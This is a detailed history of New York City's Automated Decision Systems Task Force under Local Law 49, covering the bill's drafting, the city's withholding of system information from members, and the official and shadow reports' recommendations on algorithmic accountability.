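# New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2017–2019) and its aftermath

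## Why did New York City create the task force, and what did the law ask of it?

Local Law 49 of 2018 created New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force, an advisory body, to recommend how the city should govern the algorithms its agencies use to make decisions about people. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed its members that May and released its report on 19 November 2019. Two weeks later, a coalition of outside critics published a "shadow report", *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), through the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York. According to the shadow report, no other American jurisdiction had created such a body before. The shadow report is also the fullest history of the bill. Its editor, Rashida Richardson, testified for the bill in 2017 on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU).

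An automated decision system (ADS) is a computer program that makes a decision or helps someone make one. It takes in data about people or places, applies fixed rules or a statistical model, and produces a result such as a school assignment, a risk score or a map of where to send police.

New York already used many automated decision systems in 2017. The best known matched children with public high schools. According to Education Week (2017), it used a published method, the Gale-Shapley algorithm, to match each family's ranked list of schools with each school's admissions rules and preferences. The medical examiner's laboratory had written its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to analyse difficult DNA samples, and thousands of criminal cases had relied on it. ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms* reports that no other laboratory in the country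 ever adopted the tool, and that its inventors acknowledged a 30 percent margin of error in one key input. The police department had begun using algorithms to help decide where to deploy officers, and in 2015 it piloted a platform called HunchLab, according to Civicas' *The Right Way to Regulate Algorithms*. It had also used Palantir software that, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote, combined arrest records, licence-plate scans and other data to graph connections between people.

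People affected by such decisions had few ways to learn how they were made. A court order kept the DNA tool's source code secret until October 2017, when a federal judge lifted the order at ProPublica's request. Open-records laws were the usual route to such information, but the NYCLU complained that agencies' responses were typically slow, incomplete or irrelevant. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sued the police after requesting records on predictive policing and receiving none. Anyone could look up the school-assignment algorithm on Wikipedia, but Neil Dorosin, who had helped the school system introduce it, told Education Week that many people still did not understand it.

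### From source code to a task force

James Vacca, a Bronx council member who chaired the City Council's Committee on Technology, took up the city's use of automated decision systems during his last term. Constituents had asked him about results he could not explain. He often gave the example of a child who gets a sixth-choice high school, and argued that the family has a right to know why. He also credited ProPublica's earlier investigation of racially biased software that scored criminal defendants for risk.

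On 24 August 2017 he introduced Int. 1696, a bill that would have required any agency using algorithms for "targeting services to persons, imposing penalties upon persons, or policing" to publish the source code. According to the Council's summary, quoted in NYU Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* (2017), agencies would also have had to accept data sets from members of the public, run them through the system and return the output. A tenant or a defence lawyer could in principle have changed one fact, such as an address, and seen whether the result was different. Less than two weeks later, ProPublica and the *New York Times* published their investigation of the medical examiner's DNA tool, which gave the bill's supporters a local scandal to cite.

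The committee heard the bill on 16 October. Don Sunderland, a deputy commissioner in the city's information-technology department, warned that publication would give "a roadmap for bad actors to attack crucial city systems" and said the city might struggle even to identify the relevant code for older systems. *Algorithmic transparency legislation hearing 10/16/17*, a set of rough notes by one attendee, abehmiel (2017), records other objections from city officials, though abehmiel cautions that the notes may contain errors. The officials argued that the bill covered every program the city ran, so the interesting systems would be hard to find among so much irrelevant code. They also argued that people could invent data until they got the answer they wanted, and that algorithms only supplemented human decisions. Taline Sanassarian of Tech:NYC, a trade group with about 500 members, told the committee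 that forcing companies to publish proprietary code could have "a chilling effect" on firms willing to work for the city.

Most of the public witnesses supported the bill. The NYCLU argued that error and bias can enter a system at every stage, and that people cannot correct a system they cannot inspect. It noted that programmers in Colorado had written more than 900 mistakes into the state's benefits software, which then wrongly denied medical coverage to cancer patients and pregnant women. Public defenders described the DNA tool and the scores that courts use in setting bail. Hidalgo (2017), speaking for the civic-technology group BetaNYC in *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)*, said that trade secrets should never prevent city government from being accountable. Several programmers disputed the security argument, and one pointed out that OpenSSL, which protects much of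 the traffic on the internet, is public software.

Researchers who sympathised with the bill raised the more searching criticisms of it. A witness from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argued that code reveals little without data, because the same algorithm can give different results after training on different data sets. The witness proposed that agencies publish how they collect their data, along with statistical summaries and artificial data sets that protect privacy. A researcher from Cornell Tech doubted that the public could learn much by submitting test cases, since testing a closed system usually takes thousands of queries. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who testified that day and later joined the task force, said in a talk on the law that "algorithmic transparency is not synonymous with releasing the source code".

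These critics wanted a different kind of disclosure, but the city would have had trouble providing any. According to the attendee's notes, the hearing revealed that New York had no comprehensive list of its data analytics teams, let alone of their algorithms.

Vacca told Education Week that the feedback would lead to significant revisions. Richardson also questioned the single rule, asking in an interview with City & State New York (2017) that November whether one model of regulation could suit both the police and the schools. According to the shadow report, at least one draft from October and November was a compromise. It would have required the mayor to publish a list of every ADS that city agencies used, with the purpose of each and the decisions it made or assisted. The mayor would also have had to issue either a plan for releasing technical information about each system or a detailed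 statement of what prevented its release. The draft also added a task force to advise on the harder questions.

The version that reached the committee on 7 December, Int. 1696-A, kept only the task force. Richardson attributes the change to "legislative negotiations" and does not say who insisted on it. The mayor's office had said it supported the bill's intent but objected to its scope, and the final text fully met that objection.

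Four days later the Council passed the bill 47–0. The New York City Council's *Minutes of the Proceedings for the Stated Meeting* (2017) list the other four members as absent.

De Blasio never signed the bill. A New York mayor has 30 days to sign or veto a bill, and if the mayor does neither, it becomes law. The New York City Council's file on the bill (2017) gives 11 January 2018 as the day it became law by default. The city clerk's certificate, at the foot of the New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), has the bill "returned unsigned by the Mayor on January 17, 2018", and the city's lawyers certified that he had neither approved nor disapproved it in time. Stump, in *New York City's Push for Accountable Algorithms*, wrongly wrote that de Blasio signed the bill on 11 January, and Business Insider's *The first bill to examine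 'algorithmic bias' in government agencies* also wrongly reported a signature. The missing signature did not affect the law's force, but it meant that a mayor who had declined to endorse the task force would choose its members.

### What Local Law 49 says

The law defines an automated decision system (ADS) as any computerized implementation of an algorithm, including those derived from machine learning or other data processing, used "to make or assist in making decisions". An agency ADS is one that a city agency uses for decisions about rules, policies or actions that affect the public. The law defines agencies as only those bodies whose heads the mayor appoints, which excludes the offices of elected officials such as the comptroller.

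The words "or assist" bring in programs that merely advise a caseworker, which rules out the argument city officials had made in October. The definition is also broader than the one in Vacca's first bill, which covered only services, penalties and policing, even though the duties in the bill had shrunk. It is so broad that the task force would spend months arguing over how to distinguish an ADS from an ordinary spreadsheet.

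The mayor, or someone the mayor designated, had 120 days to convene the task force and had sole power to appoint its members and chair. The members had to include experts in the fairness, accountability and transparency of such systems, and people from charities that represent New Yorkers whom the systems affect. Within 18 months of its creation the task force had to send the mayor and the speaker of the Council a report with recommendations on at least six subjects:

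- (a) criteria for choosing which agency ADS should come under the procedures that the task force recommends;
- (b) a procedure by which a person can request and receive an explanation of a decision that an agency ADS made or helped to make;
- (c) a procedure by which the city can determine whether an agency ADS disproportionately affects people on the basis of characteristics such as age, race, religion, gender, disability or citizenship status;
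- (d) a procedure for dealing with cases in which a system with such an impact has harmed someone;
- (e) a process for publishing enough information about each agency ADS to let the public "meaningfully assess" how it works and how the city uses it, including technical information "where appropriate";
- (f) the feasibility of archiving these systems, together with the data behind them.

A system has a disproportionate impact, the subject of (c) and (d), when its effects are markedly worse for people who share a legally protected characteristic, whether or not anyone intended this. In the 1970s, for example, New York's fire department relied on analysis by the RAND Corporation to decide which fire stations to close, and Stump writes that biased data and flawed analysis led it to close stations in minority communities. Rodrick Wallace, an epidemiology researcher, had criticised RAND's models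 at the October hearing. He argued that they measured how fast engines arrived instead of the damage that fires did, and so steered cuts towards tenement districts with many fires. A model can have a disproportionate impact even if it holds no information on race. Local Law 49 sets no threshold for how large a difference in outcomes must be to count, which left the hardest part of (c) to the task force.

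Some of the six subjects are narrow. Subject (d) covers harm only from systems that the city has already found to have a disproportionate impact. It would not cover a coding error that cut off benefits at random and hurt every group alike. The archive in (f) need not include systems that the city had stopped using before the law took effect, and by December 2017 the medical examiner no longer used the Forensic Statistical Tool for new cases. The archive could therefore omit the tool, even though it had been the strongest New York example in support of the bill and defence lawyers were still asking for a review of the old convictions.

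The law does not require anyone to disclose information if doing so would break another law, interfere with police investigations or operations, compromise public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. An earlier clause lets the mayor or the chair limit who attends task force meetings when such information might come up, so an outside expert whom the mayor had appointed to study these systems could lawfully be excluded from a discussion of one. These exemptions cover most of what the city and Tech:NYC had objected to in October. They apply most strongly to policing and to software from private vendors, two of the areas in which the bill's supporters had most wanted disclosure.

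### What the law left out

Harihareswara, a programmer who had testified in October, read the final text within a week of the vote and described its weak points in *Bill 1696 and Learning Old Systems* (2017). The Council had no say in appointments, and the text did not mention public hearings. The city could also ignore the task force's advice, because nothing in the law "shall require compliance with the task force's recommendations". The mayor only had to post the report online within ten days of receiving it, and the task force had to dissolve within about two months.

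A larger gap was that Local Law 49 gave the members no power to demand documents and did not require agencies to answer questions or describe their systems. Under the autumn draft, the members could have started from the mayor's published list. The final law asked them for criteria to sort the city's systems but did not require anyone to tell them what those systems were.

Few people seem to have noticed at the time that the law required only recommendations. The NYCLU announced on the day of the vote that the task force would "review New York City agencies' use of algorithms", and Stoyanovich's slides described a body that "surveys current use of algorithms and data in City agencies", but the text includes neither task. Richardson points out that when the disclosure duties were removed from the bill, no city official suggested that a list of existing systems would be beyond the task force's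 remit. The outside experts who joined in May 2018 had some reason to expect to see the systems, but they had no legal way to insist on it.

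## Why could members not examine the city's systems?

For most of the task force's eighteen months, its members saw none of the systems that the city used. City officials ran the task force and decided what members saw. They argued that nobody could say which programs counted as automated decision systems, and that showing the programs to members might breach privacy, security or the law. Several members from outside government rejected both arguments, and two of them complained to the City Council.

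### Who sat on the task force

De Blasio named the chairs and the outside members on 16 May 2018. In the city's press release, he called the task force "an important first step" towards transparency. The first chairs were Emily Newman, acting director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, and Brittny Saunders, a deputy commissioner at the city's Commission on Human Rights. By April 2019, Jeff Thamkittikasem, the new director of Operations, had replaced Newman, and Kelly Jin, the city's chief analytics officer, had joined as a third chair.

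The official report, published that November (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019), lists 17 members besides the three chairs. Six worked for the city, one each from the police, the mayor's criminal justice office, the child welfare agency, and the departments of education, social services and transportation. The other eleven came mostly from universities and advocacy groups. They included Stoyanovich, Solon Barocas, who studies fairness in machine learning at Cornell and Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now. The head of Tech:NYC, the trade group that had warned against Vacca's first bill, was also a member. Counting the chairs, city officials held nine of the 20 seats. Everyone served unpaid while holding another job.

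In January 2018 a coalition of researchers and advocates urged the mayor not to appoint staff from agencies that faced lawsuits or public criticism over their systems. It named the police and the criminal justice office, but the mayor appointed officials from both. Peter Koo, by then chair of the Council's Committee on Technology, asked in a letter whether anyone had considered this advice. The letter is in AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019).

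The full task force held more than a dozen formal meetings, and smaller groups met several dozen times. City staff arranged the meetings, did research and interviewed members one by one. Officials briefed members on how the city hears appeals, buys goods and services, protects privacy and enforces its human rights law. All the regular meetings were private, and the city published no minutes. Officials defended this as a way to let members speak freely.

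Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, left the task force after nearly a year. In *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, Cahn and O'Sullivan (2019) said that city staff steered the task force. Officials often brought a ready-made agenda, and members felt like commentators on a process they were supposed to lead. An outside organisation, which Cahn called the Jane Family Foundation, first gave background briefings, then proposed policy language, and was increasingly writing a first draft of the report. The city phased out the organisation's role after members complained, and the official report mentions only "external support".

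### Is a spreadsheet an automated decision system?

Members spent much of the first year on the definition of "automated decision system". The official report uses a spreadsheet to show how broadly the law's words "or assist" apply. If an employee adds up some figures with a sum formula and acts on the total, the formula counts as an automated decision system under a literal reading of the law, just as a predictive model built with machine learning does. An internet search might also count.

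Officials found such a broad definition unmanageable. It covered a potentially huge number of tools, many of which did only routine clerical work. Some members feared that agencies would waste effort on office software and neglect the systems the Council had in mind. They also feared that no agency could carry out recommendations that applied to everything.

Whittaker disagreed that the breadth was a problem. In a passage quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, she wrote that members from outside government had "repeatedly argued that a broad definition of ADS is important". She thought a tool's purpose should decide whether it counts, whatever software it runs on. A formula that totals a stationery order would not count, but the same formula would if a caseworker used it to weigh the factors that decide whether a family receives benefits.

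This test excludes the stationery order but not all spreadsheets. Applying it, however, requires knowing what each tool is for, and only the agencies knew that. To address this, the coalition had suggested in August 2018 that agencies keep a public record of the systems they excluded, such as "short-lived Microsoft Excel formulae", with a reason for each exclusion. Anyone would be able to challenge an entry.

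The task force took up neither idea. In late May 2019 it published a checklist for deciding whether a tool qualified. But the checklist largely repeated the law's wording, and members said publicly that they had not agreed on it. They never settled on another definition and instead turned to criteria for ranking systems by priority.

The unsettled definition also became an argument against showing members any examples. According to the official report, some members thought it would be hard to identify tools that met the law's definition. That was a weak reason to show them nothing, because the dispute concerned borderline cases such as spreadsheets. The school-matching algorithm was plainly an automated decision system, and members could have studied it while they debated the definition.

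### The hearing of 4 April 2019

The coalition had been pressing the task force since its first summer. Its letter of 17 August 2018 addressed all six subjects in Local Law 49 and named experts to consult in 17 fields. It proposed a public list of systems and a 20-day deadline for explaining a decision, or five business days for critical matters such as public benefits. According to Richardson, the chairs and some of the mayor's staff met a few local experts and advocates without telling the members or the public.

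On 1 March 2019 the coalition sent another letter, AI Now Institute's *New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2019), asking the task force to begin public engagement "expeditiously" so that public input could shape the report. On 26 March the city comptroller, the elected official who audits city agencies, sent the chairs questions about eight types of system that agencies were using. The task force announced two public forums the next day, but the Council's Committee on Technology still called the chairs to a hearing.

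Stoyanovich and Barocas told the committee that members had asked many times for information about the city's systems and had received none (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). They said the city had not identified "even a single system". The day before the hearing, officials suggested for the first time that they might provide two examples, but they gave no date.

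Members had meanwhile developed their own questionnaire, called ADS Cards, which asked the people who build and run a system for specific details about it. The idea came from recent research on documenting software, including "model cards", which describe what a model is for and where it is likely to fail. Stoyanovich and Barocas considered the cards promising, but at the start of 2019 the city had the task force abandon them "for reasons that remain unclear". Privacy or security concerns do not readily explain that decision, because an agency can describe a system's purpose and design without handing over source code or anyone's records.

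The two professors made three requests:

- The Council should urge the city to give members enough information and examples to work with. If the city refused, the Council should amend the law to give members legal authority to demand them.
- If collecting the information needed more time, the Council should extend the deadline, because it was "more important to do this work right than to do it quickly".
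- The Council should oversee the task force more actively and consistently.

They added that because the leadership did not seem committed to transparency, they doubted the city would act on recommendations that were largely about it. The Council did not amend the law.

The chairs disputed few of these facts. In a letter to Thamkittikasem on 26 April, Koo quoted him as telling the committee that the task force was "not going to produce a list of algorithms in use by the city". Thamkittikasem had also said he had taken no steps to obtain examples and that defining the category had "taken more time than we originally thought". The Mayor's Office of Operations, which he headed, would draft the report. According to the shadow report, the chairs also admitted that members had not reviewed any New York system.

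There was disagreement about whether the work required examples. In *Open Algorithms Law*, their testimony for the research institute Data & Society, Haven and Selbst (2019) made the fullest case that it did. They argued that fairness means different things in different settings, so an expert who understands the trade-offs in pretrial release has learned nothing about school choice. They also argued that because Local Law 49 calls for recommendations on agencies' own systems, the mandate required access to those systems. General advice was already available in academic work, where methods are often tested on small invented problems.

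Some members argued that the recommendations had to suit many different agencies, as well as systems that did not yet exist, so too much detail would suggest more certainty than the members had. This is a reason to keep the recommendations general, but not to write them without first examining any systems.

The city's remaining objection was confidentiality. Officials said they had to check whether the law allowed them to show members a given system, and whether doing so would expose personal data, weaken the city's security or reveal a vendor's secrets. Local Law 49 recognised most of these concerns in its exemptions. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that the concerns were real, but objected to their use as "blanket reasons". Members could weigh a specific risk only if they knew what it was and had the basic facts about the system. Jin, one of the three chairs, ran the Mayor's Office of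 Data Analytics, which removed identifying details from data in its own work. Koo asked whether the city had considered doing the same for the task force.

Koo's letter contained thirteen numbered groups of questions, one of which concerned an apparent contradiction. Thamkittikasem had testified that he had not sought examples, but eleven days later he told The Verge, a technology news site, that the task force was working on providing some, including two from the transport and education departments. Koo asked what these examples were. Thamkittikasem replied to the letter on 22 May.

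### What outsiders already knew

A week after the hearing, AI Now used press reports and public documents to publish its own chart of automated decision systems known to be used in New York, along with others from elsewhere. The New York entries covered child welfare, criminal justice, education, fire, housing, public benefits and public health. For the police alone, the chart listed licence-plate readers, facial recognition, predictive policing and social media monitoring. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law group, thought the list was probably incomplete because the police often concealed what they used.

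The chart weakened the claim that the city could not name any systems. Other groups then offered the task force more detail. The Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, described the tools that a defendant might meet at each stage of a criminal case. One tool helped decide who could join a supervised release programme, and it penalised people so heavily for their age that the city had to create an alternative for the young defendants it excluded. Legal Aid and other defenders had analysed that tool with statisticians and offered to share the results. The probation department used another tool to recommend sentences for juveniles. A Canadian team had developed it using Canadian data, and Legal Aid did not believe that anyone had tested it on New Yorkers.

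AI Now also showed how knowledge of one system could lead to a specific recommendation. In 2019 an error in school admissions sent false rejections to 144 students at a sought-after school. Families could appeal a high school assignment only on fixed grounds, such as medical hardship, and a mistake by the matching system was not one of them. AI Now urged the task force to recommend changing such appeals procedures.

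Outsiders could not easily learn how the systems worked. The Brennan Center told the task force that it had sued for records on predictive policing and needed a little over a year to win a court order for many of them. The police then took almost another year to produce some of those records. Even then, the center did not fully understand the system. It asked the task force to evaluate the software because a body appointed by the mayor seemed better placed to do so.

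### The public forums and community sessions

New York Law School in Manhattan hosted both of the task force's public forums. The one on 30 April 2019 dealt with fairness and accountability, and the one on 30 May with transparency. Invited experts spoke for the first two hours, when only members could question them, and the public had the last hour. One expert, Sarah Kaufman, raised concerns about data collection, the detection of people and record retention in transport, according to NYU Wagner's *Considering Automated Decisions in Transportation* (2019).

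The official and shadow reports give different impressions of how open this process was. In the official account, public engagement was "of utmost importance". The forums were free, and the task force streamed them live and posted the videos and transcripts online. It then held six smaller sessions across all five boroughs and collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, advocates, experts and its own members.

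Richardson reports lower attendance. At the April forum, the organisers halved the hour set aside for the public, without explanation, after people began asking about public education and access. Some pointed out that evening events in Manhattan were hard for many New Yorkers to attend. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019) describes the April forum as little advertised and its audience as sparse, and notes that task force members confirmed they still had no list of city systems. Twelve members of the public spoke in May. Hidalgo (2019) had already complained in *Oversight hearing of Local Law 49 of 2018 (Open Algorithms Law)* that the task force's website had no meeting notes or timeline.

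The two accounts differ most over the community sessions. The official report lists six, including one with the Atlantic Plaza Towers Tenant Association in Brooklyn, whose members had told the May forum about their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrance. According to Richardson, one chair and one member of the task force attended. Koo asked the task force to advertise the July session in Queens on its website, but it did not, and the only public notices were at the library and on his own Twitter account. Turnout was small. The task force also never used its website to announce the later sessions in Staten Island and the Bronx. The official report lists two sessions at a city youth event, which the shadow report does not mention.

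The accounts are compatible. The task force recorded and published its two forums, but did little to tell people about the smaller meetings. It acknowledged that many of the communities it most wanted to reach had more pressing concerns, and that people engaged best when discussing policy areas close to their own lives. Such discussions were difficult to arrange when the city would not say which systems it used. The Legal Defense Fund asked how people could discuss these systems without basic information about them, and reported that one task force member had agreed with this criticism at the May forum.

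### The four examples

According to the official report, the task force eventually reviewed four examples, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments, after developing procedures for legal review and obtaining approval. Laura Feyer, a city spokesperson, cited the same four fields in reply to MuckRock. But Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) reported, from members and observers, that the task force had failed to get basic information about the systems in use.

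The official report gives no dates for these reviews, but they must have taken place between the hearing on 4 April, when the chairs said that members had reviewed nothing, and the report's publication in November. By the hearing, the task force had spent almost a year of its eighteen months without an example. The report also does not name the four systems or describe what members saw of them, so it is unclear whether they examined data and test results or only heard a presentation.

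Three of the examples came from agencies with a seat on the task force. The other three agencies with seats, responsible for child welfare, social services and criminal justice policy, supplied none. Their fields include decisions about removing children from their families, paying benefits and holding people before trial, where mistakes can do some of the worst harm. The recommendations in the official report do not refer to any of the four examples.

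## What did the official report recommend, and how did the shadow report differ?

The task force recommended a new central office to guide city agencies, and left that office to write most of the rules. The official report contains eight recommendations, divided into 27 sub-recommendations, under three themes:

- To build capacity, the city should create a central body for automated decision systems, phase in their management by priority, and give agencies the money, staff and expertise they need.
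- To broaden public discussion, the city should teach people about the systems and involve them in its work on them.
- To formalise management, agencies should report and publish information about their systems, handle questions about them through existing channels, and assess them for disproportionate impact.

### A central office and a ranking

The task force called the central body the Organizational Structure and gave it six jobs. Its staff would write citywide policies, set guidelines for ranking systems, advise agencies, take comments from the public and experts, review what agencies reported, and devise a method for detecting disproportionate impact. If they found a problem, they could only recommend a response to the agency. According to the official report, members disagreed on whether the body should have enforcement powers, so the task force recommended only the functions they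 agreed on.

The ranking took the place of an agreed definition of "automated decision system". Each agency would use the guidelines to identify its highest-priority systems and deal with those first. The task force listed the minimum factors the guidelines should cover, in four groups: what a tool does and whether it uses machine learning or personal data; how easily someone can explain it; its costs and benefits; and how serious and lasting its effects on people might be. A sum formula in a spreadsheet would rank low, while a model that scored families for child welfare investigators would presumably rank high.

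The list has no weights or cut-offs and does not always make clear whether an item should raise or lower a system's priority. If a caseworker already reviews a program's results by hand, an agency might rank the program lower because someone can catch its mistakes, or higher because the review shows how much depends on the results. Large savings could justify either closer scrutiny or avoiding any delay. An agency that wanted to keep a system out of the top rank could probably find a reason. The task force called for "quality assurance" to make sure agencies identified the right systems, but did not say who would provide it.

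The task force proposed phasing in the work to avoid burdening agencies with "a spate of new or infeasible requirements" before anyone had tested them. The concern was fair, since the city had no common rules for these systems. But the task force set no date for any phase, so an agency could follow the advice and still delay the work for years.

### What people could find out

The Organizational Structure would publish plain-language material about the systems and run a website where people could ask about them. Agencies would consult affected communities while developing or buying a system, unless the law prevented it or consultation was "contrary to the need for the efficient operation of government". They would also report the purpose of each of their highest-priority systems, technical details such as the type of model and data, and any test results. The city would publish these reports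 after a legal and security review, starting with the most important systems. The official report suggests that agencies might provide "descriptions of source code", but does not recommend that they publish the code.

The task force recommended that people who wanted to question a decision mostly use existing channels, such as an agency's hotline or a request under the state's Freedom of Information Law, the kind of route the NYCLU had called slow in 2017. It also recommended guidelines to help staff answer questions about automated systems, and a single online portal for submitting those questions. Local Law 49 had asked for a procedure by which a person could "request and receive" an explanation, but the recommendations mainly covered how to request one and set no deadline for a reply.

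Its advice on detecting disproportionate impact was more precise. Agencies would assess their own highest-priority systems and could have outside experts do parts of the work. At a minimum, they would compare both outcomes and errors between groups. Comparing outcomes alone can miss unequal treatment. A program might approve half the applicants in each of two groups, yet wrongly reject eligible people in one group twice as often as in the other.

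### How well did the recommendations answer the law?

An appendix to the official report marks which of the law's six subjects each sub-recommendation addresses. Of the 27 sub-recommendations, 17 address at least one subject, and several address more than one. The other ten give general advice, such as to fund agencies properly, train staff and keep the rules flexible. Explanations and public information have the most sub-recommendations, with six each. Archiving has two.

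These counts overstate the coverage. Four sub-recommendations are marked as addressing subject (d), what to do when a system with a disproportionate impact has harmed someone. One of them creates the Organizational Structure, and the other three concern questions from the public. The task force's only real procedure for responding to a disproportionate impact appears under subject (c). Officials would promptly meet the agency's staff and draw up a plan to reduce or remove the effects "as appropriate". People already harmed would get directions to any existing remedies, and perhaps guidance on challenging the decision with the agency.

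The law directed the task force to consider whether the city could feasibly archive its systems and their data. The task force listed this as unresolved because members had not settled which parts of a system to keep, for how long, or at what cost. It made two sub-recommendations, which were to develop best practices on matters such as data retention and to keep old versions of the descriptions that agencies publish. Under these recommendations, a researcher might years later be able to read an agency's description of a system but have no way to run it.

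The task force also left software contracts for others to study. Most members agreed that companies' secrecy claims could keep important information from the public, but they thought city purchasing was too complex to resolve in the time they had.

### Who wrote the shadow report?

Richardson edited the shadow report and wrote it with 26 other contributors, many of them from AI Now, the NYCLU, the ACLU, the Brennan Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. The contributors included Rodrick Wallace, who had criticised the fire department's models at the 2017 hearing, and Cahn. Twenty-two organisations endorsed the report, including the Atlantic Plaza Towers Tenant Association, which had met members of the task force that summer. Whittaker was the only task force member to endorse it.

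The name suggests a reply to the official report, and in testimony to the City Council the AI Now Institute (2024) described it as "a response". But a note at the front of the shadow report explains that the contributors wrote it in anticipation of the official report and did not formally review it. Neither document therefore compares the two sets of proposals. Both cover the six subjects in Local Law 49, which makes a direct comparison possible:

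| Subject in Local Law 49 | Sub-recommendations in the official report | What the official report proposes | What the shadow report proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Which systems to cover | 4 | Agencies rank their own systems, using guidelines still to be written | A broad definition, with a public record of excluded systems that anyone can challenge |
| (b) Explaining a decision | 6 | Existing channels for questions and a new online portal, with no deadline | A reply within 20 days, or five business days for critical matters such as benefits |
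| (c) Finding disproportionate impact | 5 | Internal assessments of the highest-priority systems, with no numerical threshold | A standard for each use, with a four-fifths test as an example, and consultation before and during design |
| (d) Responding to harm | 4 | A prompt meeting of officials and an action plan | Suspension, or a public redesign if suspension would do more harm, and a right to sue |
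| (e) Informing the public | 6 | Publication of agency reports after legal and security review, highest priority first | A public list of systems with no exceptions, and an impact assessment before an agency buys or builds one |
| (f) Archiving | 2 | Best practices on data retention and old versions of published reports; feasibility unresolved | Archived logs of changes to code and models, with reasons, and access to archived data for outside researchers |

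The public list would revive the central idea of the autumn 2017 draft bill. People could read it online or in print at branches of the New York Public Library. It would include each system's purpose, whom it affected and how to challenge its decisions, along with technical information that could include source code. An agency that wanted to withhold details would have to explain why to the City Council and the comptroller, but it could not keep the system off the list.

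In support of the archive proposal, Richardson notes that the data showing that police had unlawfully targeted Black and Latino New Yorkers in stop-and-frisk searches became available only through a lawsuit. She argues that outside researchers could have identified the practice without costly litigation if they had been able to study such records earlier.

The contributors also made recommendations for individual agencies, which the task force had avoided doing. They wanted the child welfare agency to get court authorisation before removing any child from a family, and never to remove one solely because of a program's prediction. The agency had removed 1,854 children without prior authorisation in the 2018 fiscal year. The contributors also wanted parents to learn the scores that a program had given them. They recommended that the education department reform its school appeals, as AI Now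 had already urged, and suspend any adoption of facial recognition in schools until there was more research and regulation. They also recommended that the jails stop using arrest records and alleged gang membership to decide who could join programmes such as literacy classes.

The shadow report recommends that agencies refuse to cover a private vendor's legal costs when its software causes harm. According to the report, the software company SAS Institute demands such coverage in its contracts. The report also recommends requiring vendors to guarantee that their products comply with anti-discrimination law and to waive trade secrecy where it would prevent independent testing. Richardson told Nextgov that New York had the purchasing power to insist on disclosure, and that companies unwilling to be transparent "should be left off the NYC payroll".

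The coalition's proposals are far more specific than the task force's, but they would be harder to carry out. Its definition is even broader than the law's, because it covers processes as well as software if they are meant to help people make decisions or to make decisions for them. Every new system that met the definition would need an impact assessment and a public comment period, unless the agency recorded a reason to exclude it. The task force's members included officials from the police and education departments, which the coalition did not have to persuade.

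### An example: the four-fifths test

One common test for disproportionate impact comes from federal rules on hiring. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), if the selection rate for a racial, ethnic or sex group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, enforcement agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The 2024 edition keeps the same threshold.

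Suppose an agency uses a program to decide applications for emergency rent payments. There are 1,000 applicants in each of two racial groups, and the program approves 300 in group A and 500 in group B, so the approval rates are 30% and 50%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.6, which is below 0.8, so the program fails the test. It would have passed if it had approved at least 400 people in group A. Failing gives the agency a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the program is unfair, since more people in group B may have qualified.

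The shadow report's version of the test is loosely worded. It would apply when a system affects members of a protected group "at a rate that varies by four-fifths or more". Read literally, this means a difference of at least 80%. Group A's rate of 30% is only 40% lower than group B's 50%, so the program would pass unless group A's rate fell to 10% or less. The contributors almost certainly meant the usual four-fifths test, and they offered their wording only as an example for agencies to adapt. But an agency that copied it would miss most of the cases the usual test is meant to catch.

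Under the shadow report, if the agency applied the usual test, it would have to stop using the program unless it could publicly explain why the program was necessary for an important purpose and why no less discriminatory alternative would do. A separate recommendation on harm is stricter because it has no exception for necessity. The agency would have to stop at once if it had a comparable manual process. If stopping would do more harm, it would have to announce a redesign and involve affected residents within the first 90 days. The report does not explain how these two rules fit together. Rejected applicants could demand an explanation within five business days. They could also sue over injuries caused by the agency's use of the program if the Council passed the law the coalition wanted.

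Under the official report, the agency would assess the program only if it had ranked it among its highest priorities. The assessment would compare outcomes and errors for the two groups, which might show whether the program had wrongly rejected eligible people in group A. The four-fifths test cannot show this. But the task force set no threshold, so whether 0.6 was acceptable would depend on guidelines that nobody had written. If the assessment suggested an "unintended or unjustifiable" impact, officials would meet and make a plan. The agency could keep using the program in the meantime and would not have to reconsider the 700 rejected applications from group A.

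### How did people react to the official report?

Whittaker, a task force member, told WNYC in *New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses Algorithms* (2019) that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". Lindsay Greyerbiehl of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project made the same complaint in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2020), and noted that the outside coalition had agreed on a definition within weeks. Richardson called the official report "a disappointment" in PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report*. She also warned in Nextgov that it set a "dangerous precedent", because other governments might conclude that they did not need to act.

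The task force kept its recommendations general partly because, as some members had said, they had to suit many agencies and future systems. According to the official report, general recommendations were also the most likely to be carried out. Stoyanovich, who had criticised the city's secrecy in April, defended the report. She told PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* that the task force was meant to advise the city and "not to change policy immediately". She saw "significant progress" in the report and particularly valued its call for public education.

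The official report's text mostly supports Whittaker's view. Its advice to create a central office, set priorities and train staff would suit almost any large city, and none of its recommendations depends on anything task force members learned about a system in New York. An advisory body can still give specific advice, as the coalition did on the same six subjects.

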